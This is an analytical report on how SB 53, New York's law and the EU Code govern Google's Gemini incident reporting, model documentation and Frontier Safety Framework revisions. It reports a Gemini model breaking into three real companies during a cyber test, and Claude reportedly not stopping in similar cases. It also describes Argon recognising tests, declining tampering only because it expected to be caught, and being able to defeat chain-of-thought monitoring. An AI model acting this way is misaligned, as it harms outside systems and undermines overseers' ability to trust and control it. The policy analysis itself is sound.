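If a report was due anywhere, Google had to make it, because the duty falls on the model's developer, not its contractor. Irregular or one of the hacked companies could still have alerted OES, which also takes reports from the public. OES must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

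The clock would probably have started when Irregular told Google. Taking 31 July as the latest possible date, and assuming for the sake of argument that each law applied and required a report, the deadlines would have been:

- **New York:** 3 August
- **EU Code, cybersecurity breach:** 5 August
- **California:** 15 August

All three dates fall more than a month before Google's public confirmation, but Google may have sent a confidential report on time.

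The longest delay was the roughly two months between the test and Irregular's warning. None of the deadlines covers that time unless a court decides that what Irregular knew counts as what Google knew. It isn't public when Irregular noticed the breaches, or whether Google could have seen them in its own records.

The reporting deadlines don't run from when a company should have noticed an incident, so a company that monitors its tests poorly gets more time to report. Google could address this by requiring contractors to report any suspected breakout within a day and stating that requirement in its framework. The Code already expects signatories to make it easy for outsiders to tell them about serious incidents.

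#### What Google reported

A Google spokesperson said the company had "notified authorities", according to The Business Times. The statement leaves out which authorities Google notified and when. They could include OES, the AI Office, the police or a national cybersecurity agency. No public account confirms that Google reported the incident to OES or the AI Office.

Google separately decided that the breaches didn't require public disclosure, as reported in The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It was probably right about the AI laws, because their incident reports go to officials, not the public.

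Google's reasons are less convincing. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's arguments that the breaches caused no harm, that they were not a case of misalignment because Gemini stopped once it identified the systems as real, and that Google's safety checks worked as intended. Stopping was better than carrying on, and ETV Bharat notes that Anthropic's Claude did not stop in similar circumstances. But the barrier between the test and the outside world failed, and Gemini had already broken into real systems before it stopped. Other developers and potential victims could have learned from that even though nothing worse followed.

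### What reaches California, and what doesn't

California's reporting channel has been open since at least May 2026. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents. Developers also use the portal to submit their summaries of risks from internal use. The page does not define a critical safety incident or state the 15-day deadline, but refers readers to the text of the act.

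OES has not disclosed how many incident reports it has received. Its anonymised yearly reports, which begin in 2027, could show broad patterns if there are dozens of incidents. If there are only two or three, OES may have to leave out nearly everything of interest to avoid identifying the companies. Either way, the public won't learn from the yearly reports whether Google reported the May breaches.

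In a Carnegie Endowment study published in November 2026, Ziosi and others say that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and cite unauthorised access to external databases as an example of a risk that was once hypothetical. They also say that one of the state's early choices is how to sort incident information. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the study, has since joined OES.

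A wider definition would give OES more warnings, but also more trivial reports for its staff to sort through. If every successful jailbreak were reportable, staff could easily miss the few important cases. This is a fair argument for a narrow definition. Another advantage of the injury condition is that companies can apply it without much dispute.

The May breaches still suggest that the current definition is too narrow. The legislature wrote that incident reports should keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". A model that breaks into three companies when no one told it to attack a real target is a clear example, yet Google probably had no duty to tell OES. California could add to the definition unauthorised access to outside systems by a model acting without supervision, which would cover cases like this one but not ordinary jailbreaks.

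California doesn't specifically require anyone to reconsider SB 53's definition of "critical safety incident", which the Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions doesn't cover. New York's office must recommend any changes it thinks the law needs in a yearly report, but the first isn't due until 2028. Until then, California's Office of Emergency Services could invite developers to report harmless but worrying incidents voluntarily. SB 53 already encourages voluntary reports about models below its computation threshold, but not about events that don't meet its definition of an incident.

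## Gemini safety reports under the publication duties

Incident reports go to officials, so the public learns about the dangers of a Gemini model mainly from what Google publishes when it releases the model. California's SB 53 requires Google to publish a transparency report then. The EU Code requires a much more detailed Model Report, but Google sends it to the AI Office and has to publish at most a summary.

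### What each report must contain

A frontier developer must publish its transparency report before, or at the same time as, it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the developer's website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer such as Google must also summarise:

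- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the part that outside evaluators played
- anything else it did to follow the framework for that model

California lets developers include the required information in a larger document, such as a model card, which is a short description of a model's training, uses and limits. Google therefore doesn't have to publish anything called a "transparency report". The length is also largely up to Google, because a few sentences on each item might count as a summary.

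In the Code, Samwald and colleagues ask for far more. Besides justifying its decision to proceed, Google has to give the AI Office:

- a description of how it built the model, how the model differs from its others, and how people use it, including to develop or oversee other models
- the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and the topics on which the model should refuse requests
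- all test results that help to explain the risks, with the methods, the scoring and any comparison with human performance
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers draw out the model's full abilities
- reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows
- news of anything that changes the wider risk, such as a new training technique or a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read

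Google must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These let officials check Google's scoring, but five is not many. If a model gives dangerous help in 4 percent of its answers, the chance that five random answers include none of the dangerous ones is:

0.96⁵ ≈ 0.82

The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and for rare failures it would usually need one.

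A developer can leave a transparency report unchanged until it deploys another model or a substantially modified version. Google must update a Model Report whenever something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months unless, for instance, the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

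The AI Office therefore gets much better evidence than the public, which depends on the shorter document unless Google volunteers more.

### Google's documents since Gemini 2.5 Pro

In spring 2025, before any of these duties applied, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but Google still hadn't published it a week later. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google had promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments.

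The card that eventually followed was six pages long, and Fortune reported that at least one AI governance expert found its safety information "meager". Google called the suggestion that it had broken its promises "inaccurate" and said that a fuller technical report would come with the final version. That order of events would not be allowed under SB 53 today, because the law makes no exception for versions that a developer considers preliminary.

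Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, publishing a model card and safety results along with the public release, as thezvi noted at the time. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind promises more information than in earlier cards on training data, distribution and intended uses. The company explained some of its reasoning about risk in a separate framework report. For cyberattacks, for example, it considers how much a model could reduce the cost of a high-impact attack.

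Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, describes the model as based on Gemini 3 Pro and refers readers to the older model's card for hardware and software details. According to the card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, Gemini 3.1 Pro has greater cyber abilities than Gemini 3 Pro, but both models are past the alert threshold and below the CCL.

On 29 July 2026, Google DeepMind's safety page listed only one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro, and referred readers to model cards for summaries. The next full report came with Gemini 4 Argon. In the table, "unconfirmed" means that a detail has not been established and does not imply that Google left it out.

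| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flash line, up to 3.8 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Model card and full framework report | Model card | No full report listed in late July 2026; individual cards unconfirmed | 14-page model card and 217-page safety report |
| Timing | November 2025, with the public release | Model available by March 2026; date of card unconfirmed | Version 3.8 released in September 2026; date of any card unconfirmed | Restricted release announced on 30 September 2026; safety report dated October |
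| Framework version | 3.0 | Probably 3.0, as the model came before version 3.1 | Unconfirmed | 3.1, as Google assessed TCLs |
| CBRN | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | May be approaching the CCL for biological information |
| Cyber | Alert threshold reached, CCL not reached | Same, with greater abilities | Unconfirmed | May be approaching the CCL |
| Harmful manipulation | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Not among the levels Google says the model may be approaching |
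| Machine learning R&D and misalignment | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research; may be approaching the stealth TCL |
| Outside testing | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Independent testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation |

### What Google reported about Argon

Google begins the long Argon report with its safeguards, which cover training, everyday use and monitoring after launch, and with the Fairwind Program, which gives trusted defenders access. Google then assesses the misuse domains, tests the safeguards against attack, and turns to loss of control. According to thezvi, three of the assessments are new. They cover how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind, the risk of losing control of Google's models, and the models' tendencies, such as cheating on a task.

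#### The capability levels

Google's main finding is that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching several significant capability thresholds". It names the CCLs for cyberattacks and for biological information, and the TCL for stealth and situational awareness. Google defines its CCLs for a model without safeguards, so the unmitigated model is the right one to compare against them. The finding doesn't imply that the released model, which has safeguards, is equally dangerous.

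"Approaching" is harder to interpret, because it is unclear from the sentence whether Argon had come close to a CCL or reached it. A model that has come close needs a response plan, while one that has reached the CCL also needs a safety case before an external release. The detailed assessments may clarify this, but thezvi, who read them closely, found the table of thresholds "very sloppy and confusing".

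The wording is even vaguer for stealth. A model reaches that TCL when Google cannot rule out that it significantly undermines human control, and Google says it cannot rule out that a model is approaching that point. Google's list also omits the lower CBRN level, for significant harm, although a model close to the CCL for severe harm has presumably reached it.

Argon's awareness of tests makes the results less certain. thezvi reports that the model recognises much more often than before that it is being tested, and that the evidence on whether this changes its behaviour is mixed. In one piece of reasoning, Argon decided against tampering with a compiler because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". A model that behaves well because it expects to be observed might not do so otherwise. Google's CBRN assessment includes a section on test awareness and deliberate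 underperformance.

Google also relies heavily on monitoring the model's chain of thought, which it calls one of its most effective techniques. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat this monitoring when it has a reason to, though doing so somewhat reduces its performance on hard tasks. Google avoids training the model directly against the monitors because that could teach it to hide what they look for.

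#### The effect on AI research

Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. It also found that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. The two findings are compatible, because speeding up one part of a project may do little for the whole. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 20 of them spent writing code. If AI makes the coding five times faster, it takes 4 days and the whole project takes 84:

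100 ÷ 84 ≈ 1.2

The project is therefore only about 1.2 times as fast. To make it twice as fast, AI would also have to speed up the other parts, such as choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results.

Google's other accounts of Argon are consistent with this. Help Net Security reports that AI agents at Google are rewriting more than 800,000 lines of code for the core of its Fuchsia operating system, but that the new code is still going through audits, testing and review. This is ordinary software engineering, so it is little evidence about AI research, but it shows how checking can become the slow step.

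The finding matters for the framework because Google's acceleration CCL applies only once AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. That condition makes the finding partly about the past. When Google wrote the report, its researchers could have used Argon for only a limited time, and a new tool may take months to change how people work. The result is reassuring about October 2026, but Google would need to repeat the assessment to know whether it still holds.

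#### Is the report good enough?

Google easily exceeds what SB 53 requires in a transparency report. The Argon report covers risk assessments, results and safeguards at length, and has separate sections on independent external testing for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. It has no such section for the CCL and TCL assessments of loss of control, although Google may discuss outside work on that risk elsewhere.

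However, a long report is not necessarily useful. The assessment against the manipulation CCL takes up about eleven pages and the one against the cyber CCL about two, although Google thinks the model may be near the limit on cyber. thezvi complains that Google often focused on the wrong details and gave scores without explaining what they meant. He also accuses it of comparing Argon with either Gemini 3.8 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whichever let Argon come out ahead. SB 53 sets no rules for choosing comparisons. Its ban on materially misleading statements might cover a slanted comparison about catastrophic risk, but thezvi's clearest example concerns sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its users.

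The description of safeguards is vague, which thezvi attributes to trade secrets. SB 53 requires a developer to explain its redactions, but Google doesn't need to redact details it never had to include in a summary. The AI Office is entitled to those details, and Google may have given it a fuller document.

### Did Google deploy Argon before it published the report?

Google introduced Argon on 30 September, when it was already rolling the model out to trusted cyber defenders, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. The cover of the safety report gives only the month, October 2026. The report probably came out around 13 October, when Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. It could have followed the model's introduction by anything from a day to about two weeks.

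Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. The act sets no minimum number of users and doesn't require the model to be on sale or open to the public, so Google can't rely on the small size of the release. Whether the release counts as deployment depends on what the defenders were supposed to do with Argon.

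Some of Google's statements suggest that early access was meant for evaluation. Google said it would gather feedback from "early testers" while it worked on the guardrails, and that it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release. 24ur, a Slovenian news site drawing on the AFP news agency, reported that the government would get access first. If officials wanted the model to test it, their access clearly falls within the exception.

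The defenders' access looks more like use than evaluation. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* quotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, as saying that defenders would get Argon without cyber guardrails "so they can leverage its full frontier-level cybersecurity defense capabilities". If a hospital's security team relies on Argon to find and patch flaws in its systems, it is using the model, even if it also tells Google what went wrong. Nearly every early customer gives feedback, so if feedback were enough to make a release an evaluation, developers could delay almost any transparency report by calling their first customers testers.

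Help Net Security reports that the security company Wiz was already using Argon to scan critical public infrastructure and fix dangerous exposures. This is clearly real work, but the example is weaker than it looks because Google agreed to buy Wiz in 2025 and could argue that Wiz is not a third party.

Google probably deployed Argon as soon as the first defender outside the company received it for security work. That doesn't prove that Google broke the law, because Argon must also exceed the act's computation threshold, which is likely but unconfirmed, and the rollout may have taken some days to reach anyone outside Google.

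The 14-page model card may have been enough to serve as the transparency report on its own, because it includes a summary of the frontier safety assessment. If Google posted it on 30 September, it could publish the longer report later without breaching the act. The launch announcement alone would probably not have been enough. Google said there that internal and external red teams had tested its safeguards, but the act requires summaries of the risk assessments and their results.

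Google could also argue that it had little to summarise, because version 3.1 of its framework lets it skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk external release. This argument would be risky for a variant that lacks cyber guardrails when the underlying model may be approaching the cyber CCL. The release could count as low-risk only if Google had very good reason to trust everyone who received the model. Even then, the act would require Google to give the basic facts about the model and describe the other steps it had taken under the framework.

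The EU rules are more flexible about timing, so the same documents could be late in California but on time in the EU. If Google put Argon on the EU market on 30 September, it could have sent the AI Office an interim report and delivered the full one by 21 October, 15 business days later, provided the office accepted that Google was acting in good faith.

Google could publish a two-page card for each restricted release. The public would then know that an unguarded version exists and who can get it, which matters more than another hundred pages of test results. There is a reasonable case for waiting until the general release. Google was still changing the guardrails, so an early report might soon have been out of date, and details of unfinished safeguards could help an attacker. But Google could replace the card later, and SB 53 requires only summaries and allows redactions for cybersecurity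 and public safety.

### When is a Flash update "substantially modified"?

Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models. For each release, Google must first decide whether the model is a frontier model. Computation used for fine-tuning counts together with that of the original training run, so if Google makes a Flash model by fine-tuning a larger one already over the threshold, the Flash model is over it too. If Google trains a smaller model from scratch, the larger model's computation may not count, even if Google uses the larger model's answers in the training.

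A new Flash model over the threshold always needs a transparency report. Under SB 53, whether an update to an existing model also needs one depends on the developer's framework. Google's framework requires a report only if the update brings a real gain in abilities and Google believes the gain could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Suppose a Flash model solves 20 percent of the tasks in a cyber test, and Google's alert threshold is 50 percent. Three updates raise the score to 30, 40 and 48 percent. Each is a clear gain, but Google could decide that none of the updates is substantial because the model is still below the threshold. A fourth update that raises the score to 55 percent should count as substantial, because Google can no longer accept the risk solely on the grounds that the model is below every threshold.

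This outcome is defensible only if Google runs at least light tests on every update, since otherwise it wouldn't know that the fourth update was different. Google should also compare each update with the last version it fully assessed. If it compares each one only with the version just before, a series of small gains could look harmless at every step. At 48 percent, the margin is almost gone, and a cautious reviewer might already want a new assessment.

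A specialised version such as Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is a stronger candidate than a general update. If Google made it much better at cyber tasks than the ordinary Flash model, both parts of the test could apply, even with no change in its other abilities.

The test works less well when Google changes a model's safeguards. Removing cyber guardrails could make a model far more dangerous without adding to its capabilities. Under a literal reading of Google's test, this change might not meet the first condition and so might not require a new report. Google could avoid this by treating a model that stops refusing a forbidden task as one that performs better at it, but adding the removal of safeguards to the test would be clearer.

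The Code handles this better, because Google may have to update its Model Report even if the model itself has not become more capable. Its examples of reasons to update include new tools, more computing power when the model answers, and changes in how people use it. With Argon, Google raised the amount a model can write in one response from 64,000 tokens (small pieces of text) to 1 million. If it did the same for an existing Flash model, the longer reasoning could make the model more capable without retraining, and Google would be expected under the Code to consider this. Google has to finish the new assessment and the updated report before it puts a deliberate change on the market.

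Google sometimes publishes a document even when its own test may not require one, as it did with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model was stronger than Gemini 3 Pro at cyber tasks but stayed between the same two thresholds, so Google could have argued that its earlier reasons still held. It still published a model card with updated cyber results. As long as Google does this for every numbered release, the meaning of "substantially modified" matters mainly for smaller updates that keep the same name.

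### Has documentation improved since January 2026?

Google's clearest improvement in how quickly it publishes model cards came before SB 53 took effect. It published Gemini 2.5 Pro's card late and Gemini 3 Pro's at release, and both models came out in 2025. The EU duties already applied to Gemini 3 Pro, though the Commission could not yet enforce them. No public evidence shows that Google became faster after January 2026. It may have taken longer with Argon, if the time should be counted from the first restricted release.

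The evidence that documentation became fuller is stronger, but it comes mostly from one model. The Argon report is 217 pages long and adds three kinds of assessment. But in the preceding months, Google's main safety page still listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card relied on the older one for some information. If the new state duty had raised Google's standard for every release, Google would probably have published full reports on the models in between as well.

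That may be asking too much. For a modest update, a short card that refers back to a thorough earlier report can be adequate. Argon was a much larger step, with possible thresholds in several domains, so Google had more to explain, and the length of its report can't be compared directly with that of a card for a smaller release. Google's next ordinary Pro or Flash release will allow a better comparison, because it will show whether Google repeats the new assessments or drops them.

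Google wrote that it expanded the Argon report because the capabilities of frontier models are advancing quickly and managing the risks requires more transparency and accountability to the public.

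## Whether the laws caused the 2025 and 2026 revisions

Google has explained its revisions of the Frontier Safety Framework much as it explained the length of the Argon report, without mentioning the law. But it published version 3.0 less than two months after announcing that it would sign the Code, and version 3.1 less than four months after SB 53 took effect. Both versions are closer to those rules in several places than version 2.0 was. The question is whether Google made these changes because of the Code and SB 53.

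Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that the laws caused the revisions: changes that came soon after a new legal duty, wording that appears in the law and the new version but not in the old one, changes that have little use except to satisfy a legal duty, and a statement by Google that it made a change because of the law. A change would count against the claim if Google had planned it before the law existed, or if it moved the framework further from what the law requires.

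### What changed from version to version

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 in February 2025, five months before the final Code, so it is the natural baseline. The Code may already have influenced it, though, because drafts existed and Kent Walker was criticising the planned Code that month.

| Point | Version 2.0, February 2025 | Version 3.0, September 2025 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
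| Harmful manipulation | Absent | Exploratory CCL | Same |
| Misalignment | Two exploratory levels | Two illustrative levels, with no rule for accepting the risk | One TCL with a rule for accepting the risk; the higher level is gone |
| Numbers in the CCLs | Attack costs cut at least tenfold; AI progress sped up, "e.g. 2x" | None | None |
| Releases that need a safety case at a CCL | General public releases | All external releases; large-scale internal ones for machine learning R&D | All external releases; high-risk internal ones for machine learning R&D |
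| When Google tests again | "Regularly", and after an exceptional jump in ability | After meaningful new capabilities or a material gain | Only if the gain could also undermine the reasons for accepting the risk |
| Yearly duty | None | Framework "updated" at least once a year | Framework "reviewed" at least once a year |
| Security for misuse CCLs | RAND level 2 | RAND level 2 | Level 2+ |
| Who decides | Three named councils, given as examples | An unnamed "governance function" | The same, plus a short governance section |
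| Pausing | Google may put a model "on hold" | Absent | Absent |

Version 3.0 was the larger revision. In it, Google DeepMind set out how it identifies risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable, none of which version 2.0 covered systematically. Version 3.0 also introduced post-market monitoring (watching a model after its release) and a yearly check on whether Google has followed the framework.

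Version 3.1 mostly reorganised this material. Frontier Risk observes that Google already had many elements of its risk process and now presents them more clearly. Google separated "inherent" risk, which a model poses before safeguards, from the residual risk that remains after them, but version 3.0 had already mentioned residual risk in passing.

In version 3.0, Google would accept the risk of a model at a misuse CCL "if, for example," it met certain conditions. Google DeepMind made the rules firmer in version 3.1 by dropping "for example", so the conditions now read as a complete list.

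### Timing

The timing of the revisions is consistent with the laws having caused them, but it is weak evidence that they did. Google took 263 days to replace version 1.0, 230 days to replace version 2.0 and 207 days to replace version 3.0. No AI law required a framework when Google replaced version 1.0, and a company that revises its policy this frequently will often publish a new version soon after some legal deadline.

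The Code gives one specific reason for a revision in autumn 2025. It requires a signatory to confirm its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so a new framework in September left enough time. Version 2.0 would have been a poor framework to send to the AI Office because it had no rules for accepting risk and did not cover manipulation.

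SB 53 can explain much less of version 3.0, because Google published that version a week before California's governor signed the act. The legislature had already passed the bill, so Google could have read the final text but had no duty to follow it. Any effect of SB 53 should therefore appear mainly in version 3.1. Google also published that version three and a half months before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, so its date is equally consistent with influence from SB 53 or the EU rules.

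### Wording shared with the Code

The wording is much stronger evidence. None of the phrases in Google's column below appears in version 2.0.

| The Code's safety and security chapter | Google's framework | First version |
|---|---|---|
| "reasonable grounds to believe that the adequacy of their Framework and/or their adherence" | "reasonable grounds to believe the adequacy of the Framework or our adherence to it" | 3.0 |
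| "justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | "justification for why the risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | 3.0 |
| "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | "mitigations being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted" | 3.0 |
| "Hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" | "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters" | 3.0 |
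| "There may be many different versions of the same model" | "There may be many different checkpoints and versions of the same model" | 3.1 |
| "across all levels of the organisation" | "across all levels of the organization" | 3.1 |
| "checking training data for indications of tampering" | "review of model training data for signs of tampering" | 3.1 |

The first two phrases in the table are followed by the words "materially undermined" in both the Code and Google's text. Both documents also use the first phrase to specify when the company should reassess its framework early, and the second to specify when an earlier decision to accept a risk may no longer hold.

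Some overlap would be unsurprising. "High-impact capabilities", which replaced "powerful capabilities" in version 3.0, is a term from the AI Act that anyone in the field might use. But the oddly hyphenated "interface-access" is uncommon, and two groups of authors are unlikely to have independently listed the same three ways for a safeguard to fail, in the same order, just after mentioning that a model's capabilities may improve after the assessment.

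Version 3.0 also uses a term from the AI Act, apparently a leftover. In the passage on the yearly check, Google promised to assess whether the framework was appropriate "for the management of systemic risk", but it did not define "systemic risk". In version 3.1 Google replaced the term with "significant and severe risk", which matches the rest of the document and removes the clearest trace of the EU rules.

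Both texts could have copied their security language from RAND's report on protecting model weights, which Google relies on and the Code mentions as guidance. But Google already relied on that report in version 2.0 without using these phrases.

Google could also have influenced the Code. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter say they incorporated feedback from providers over several rounds of drafting. Google was also using some of the Code's ideas earlier. It had capability thresholds in 2024 and a "safety buffer" in version 2.0 that resembles the Code's safety margin. Google may even have suggested some of the shared sentences, but it left them out of its own framework in February 2025 and added them only after it had agreed to sign the Code.

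Google's use of the Code's terms doesn't always mean that it changed its conduct. In version 2.0 Google already said that it should review its safeguards periodically, using reports of attempted misuse, further tests and statistics from its monitoring. Much of what version 3.0 calls post-market monitoring, a term from the Code, may be the same practice. The yearly check on whether Google follows its own framework goes beyond version 2.0, which has only a periodic review of how Google implements the framework, with no minimum frequency.

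### What version 3.1 may owe to California

SB 53 requires new disclosures for a "substantially modified" model, a phrase version 3.0 doesn't use. In version 3.1, Google says it will determine whether "a substantial modification has been made" and gives its two-part test.

The second condition is that the change could undermine the reasons for accepting the model's risk, which is the Code's test for updating a Model Report. Google seems to have used this European test to meet a Californian requirement. The resulting rule is also less demanding than the one in version 3.0, which required a new risk assessment after any material gain in performance.

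Google made a similar addition on security. Version 3.0 discussed preventing thieves from copying a model's weights, and version 3.1 repeatedly adds "unauthorized modification", or tampering. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer". Tampering is a real danger, so Google could have added it for security reasons alone, but Google does not explain why the danger had become more important since September.

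The governance section is the best example of a change that does little except satisfy a legal duty. SB 53 requires a framework to cover governance practices that ensure the company implements its processes. Google writes that it has a governance structure "designed to ensure the robust implementation of the processes" in the framework. It then writes that responsibilities are clearly defined "across all levels of the organization", as the Code requires. Google doesn't specify in the section whom staff should ask or who decides, so the section makes more sense as a statement for regulators than as internal guidance.

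The change from "updated" to "reviewed" also fits SB 53, which requires a yearly review but an update only where appropriate. Google's earlier promise was stricter than the law, and since January 2026 California has been able to penalise it for breaking such a promise. Google may also have changed the wording simply because a framework that still works doesn't need to change every year.

The footnote on other companies' policies shows that Google's drafters knew about SB 53. It linked to Anthropic's voluntary policy in version 3.0, and Google added a link to Anthropic's page on its SB 53 compliance framework in version 3.1.

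Not every similarity to SB 53 is evidence that the act influenced Google's framework. The wording of Google's stealth TCL resembles the act's phrase about circumventing oversight mechanisms, but Google had already used that wording in version 2.0, nearly eight months before the governor signed the act, so any borrowing here would have been from Google's framework.

On internal use, SB 53 concerns models that a company uses "extensively". Version 3.0 of Google's framework had similar wording, covering "large scale internal deployments" for machine learning R&D. In version 3.1, Google changed "large scale" to "high-risk", which may identify dangerous uses better but fits the statute less well. If Google had been revising the text mainly for SB 53, it would probably have kept the old phrase.

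There is no sign of New York's influence. Google published version 3.1 three weeks after the state amended its law, and the document lacks the detailed account of incident handling that the law will require.

### Google's own account

Google has not named any law as a reason for either revision. Flynn and colleagues attributed version 3.0 to collaboration with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from using earlier versions, and "evolving best practices". For version 3.1 they added only that TCLs would help Google spot less extreme risks sooner and that the new text gave more detail on risk management.

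Google DeepMind (2025) had given much the same reasons for version 2.0, before any of these duties applied. It cited work with experts from the same three groups and its experience using the framework on models such as Gemini 2.0. Because Google gives this explanation for every revision, it can't show why a particular revision took the form it did. "Best practices" could also include the Code. CSET suggested in July 2025 that its safety chapter might indicate the norms that would shape expectations worldwide.

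One phrase in the September 2025 post resembles the Code's wording, which suggests that the law may have played a part. Flynn and colleagues describe misaligned models that might interfere with their operators' ability "to direct, modify or shut down their operations". The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "direct, modify, or shut down a model". A year later, Google's Argon report included sections on "loss of control", the Code's name for this risk, although the framework itself still uses "misalignment".

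Google's silence about the laws is only weak evidence that they didn't cause the revisions, because the company had no duty to credit them and had good reasons to present the framework as its own initiative, which it originally was.

### Other explanations

#### Google's research on manipulation

Flynn and colleagues say that the manipulation CCL "builds on and operationalizes" Google's research into how generative AI manipulates people. Google had also written in version 2.0 that future versions might include more risk domains. For the CCL, it wrote its own definition, which requires a systematic and substantial change in beliefs and behaviour that leads to severe harm, while the Code emphasises the targeting of large populations or important decision-makers. Google could have copied the Code's definition if it had wanted only to satisfy the Code.

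But manipulation was the only one of the Code's four specified risks missing from version 2.0. Google added it ten weeks after the final Code came out and gave it the same name, "harmful manipulation". Google also calls research on severe manipulation "nascent" and its own threshold "exploratory", so a company guided only by its research might have waited until it knew more. The research probably explains how Google was able to define a level, and the Code probably explains why it did so in September 2025.

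#### Promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. These promises explain version 2.0 well. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that Google announced it a week before the Paris meeting. The promises did not change between February and September 2025, so they can hardly explain what Google added during that time.

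#### Industry practice

All three versions cite publications by the Frontier Model Forum, and other companies were also revising their policies, which could explain some of the vocabulary. "Inherent risk" and "residual risk" are ordinary terms in corporate risk management and do not appear in the Code's glossary, so version 3.1's new structure may have come more from Google's own risk staff than from the EU.

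Industry practice is a weaker explanation for the rules on accepting risk. In its March survey of company frameworks, METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable, so Google had no settled practice to copy. Four months later, the Code required every signatory to write down "risk acceptance criteria", and version 3.0 has a section with that name.

A law can also influence a company through its competitors. If Google strengthened its framework after reading the compliance framework Anthropic wrote for SB 53, the law would still be part of the cause.

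#### More capable models

When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the framework, it expected to change it "significantly" as it learned from using it, and said that the risks were still beyond the models available then. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold. Google would therefore have had reason to revise its framework even if no legislature had acted.

The Code may be part of the reason for the stealth TCL. Version 3.0 had no acceptance rule for misalignment, which was tolerable only while models were too weak to evade oversight. But the Code had required such a rule for loss of control since Google signed it, so version 3.1 also closed a legal gap. More capable models and the Code's requirement would each explain the change, and Google has published nothing that shows how much either one mattered.

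Progress in cyber abilities is less convincing as a general explanation. If it had driven version 3.1, Google would probably have added a cyber threshold, but it added TCLs only for CBRN and stealth. Google also raised the recommended security for cyber to level 2+, but it did the same for manipulation and CBRN. The wording of level 2+ suggests that the Code influenced it. The Code requires protection against "non-state external threats" and "insider threats", and Google similarly names insider threats and "non-state external actors". Frontier Risk offers another reason for the change, noting that AI companies increasingly recognise insiders as a serious risk.

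### Changes that moved away from the law

Some revisions made the framework a worse fit for the law. The Code requires measurable risk tiers, and version 2.0 came closer to providing them than version 3.0 did. Version 2.0's cyber uplift CCL applied when a model cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. For AI research, Google gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Version 3.0 replaced these figures with "sufficient uplift" and "substantially accelerating".

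Flynn and colleagues say that they "sharpened" the CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. The new definitions focus more directly on severe harm, but they are harder for an outsider to check. A tester can at least try to estimate whether the cost of an attack has fallen from $1 million to $100,000, but has no comparable test for what counts as "sufficient".

Google also removed the names of people and organisations. Version 2.0 named three councils, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, as examples of bodies that would approve response plans. The AGI Safety Council would also review how Google implemented the framework. Version 2.0 listed its authors and thanked outside organisations such as METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute for their input. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 contain none of this, although both the Code and SB 53 call for a description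 of how a company allocates responsibility.

Version 2.0 also allowed for "putting deployment or further development on hold" if Google lacked adequate safeguards. Google removed this clause in version 3.0, even though it would have been useful evidence of compliance with the Code, which requires a signatory not to proceed while a risk is unacceptable.

The laws may have made Google more cautious about what it promised, but that doesn't explain the whole pattern. A clause about pausing or a named council gives a regulator something definite to check, which could be a reason to remove it. However, Google made these cuts before SB 53 became law, and specific thresholds would have helped it under the Code. In version 3.1, when California could already enforce the framework, Google made some wording firmer by deleting "for example".

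Google also failed to meet some duties that it could easily have met. The Code requires every update to include a changelog describing "how and why" the framework has changed. Version 3.1 was the first to list its main changes, but it gives a reason for only one of them. The framework still has no forecast of when models will reach the next risk tier and no procedure for incidents.

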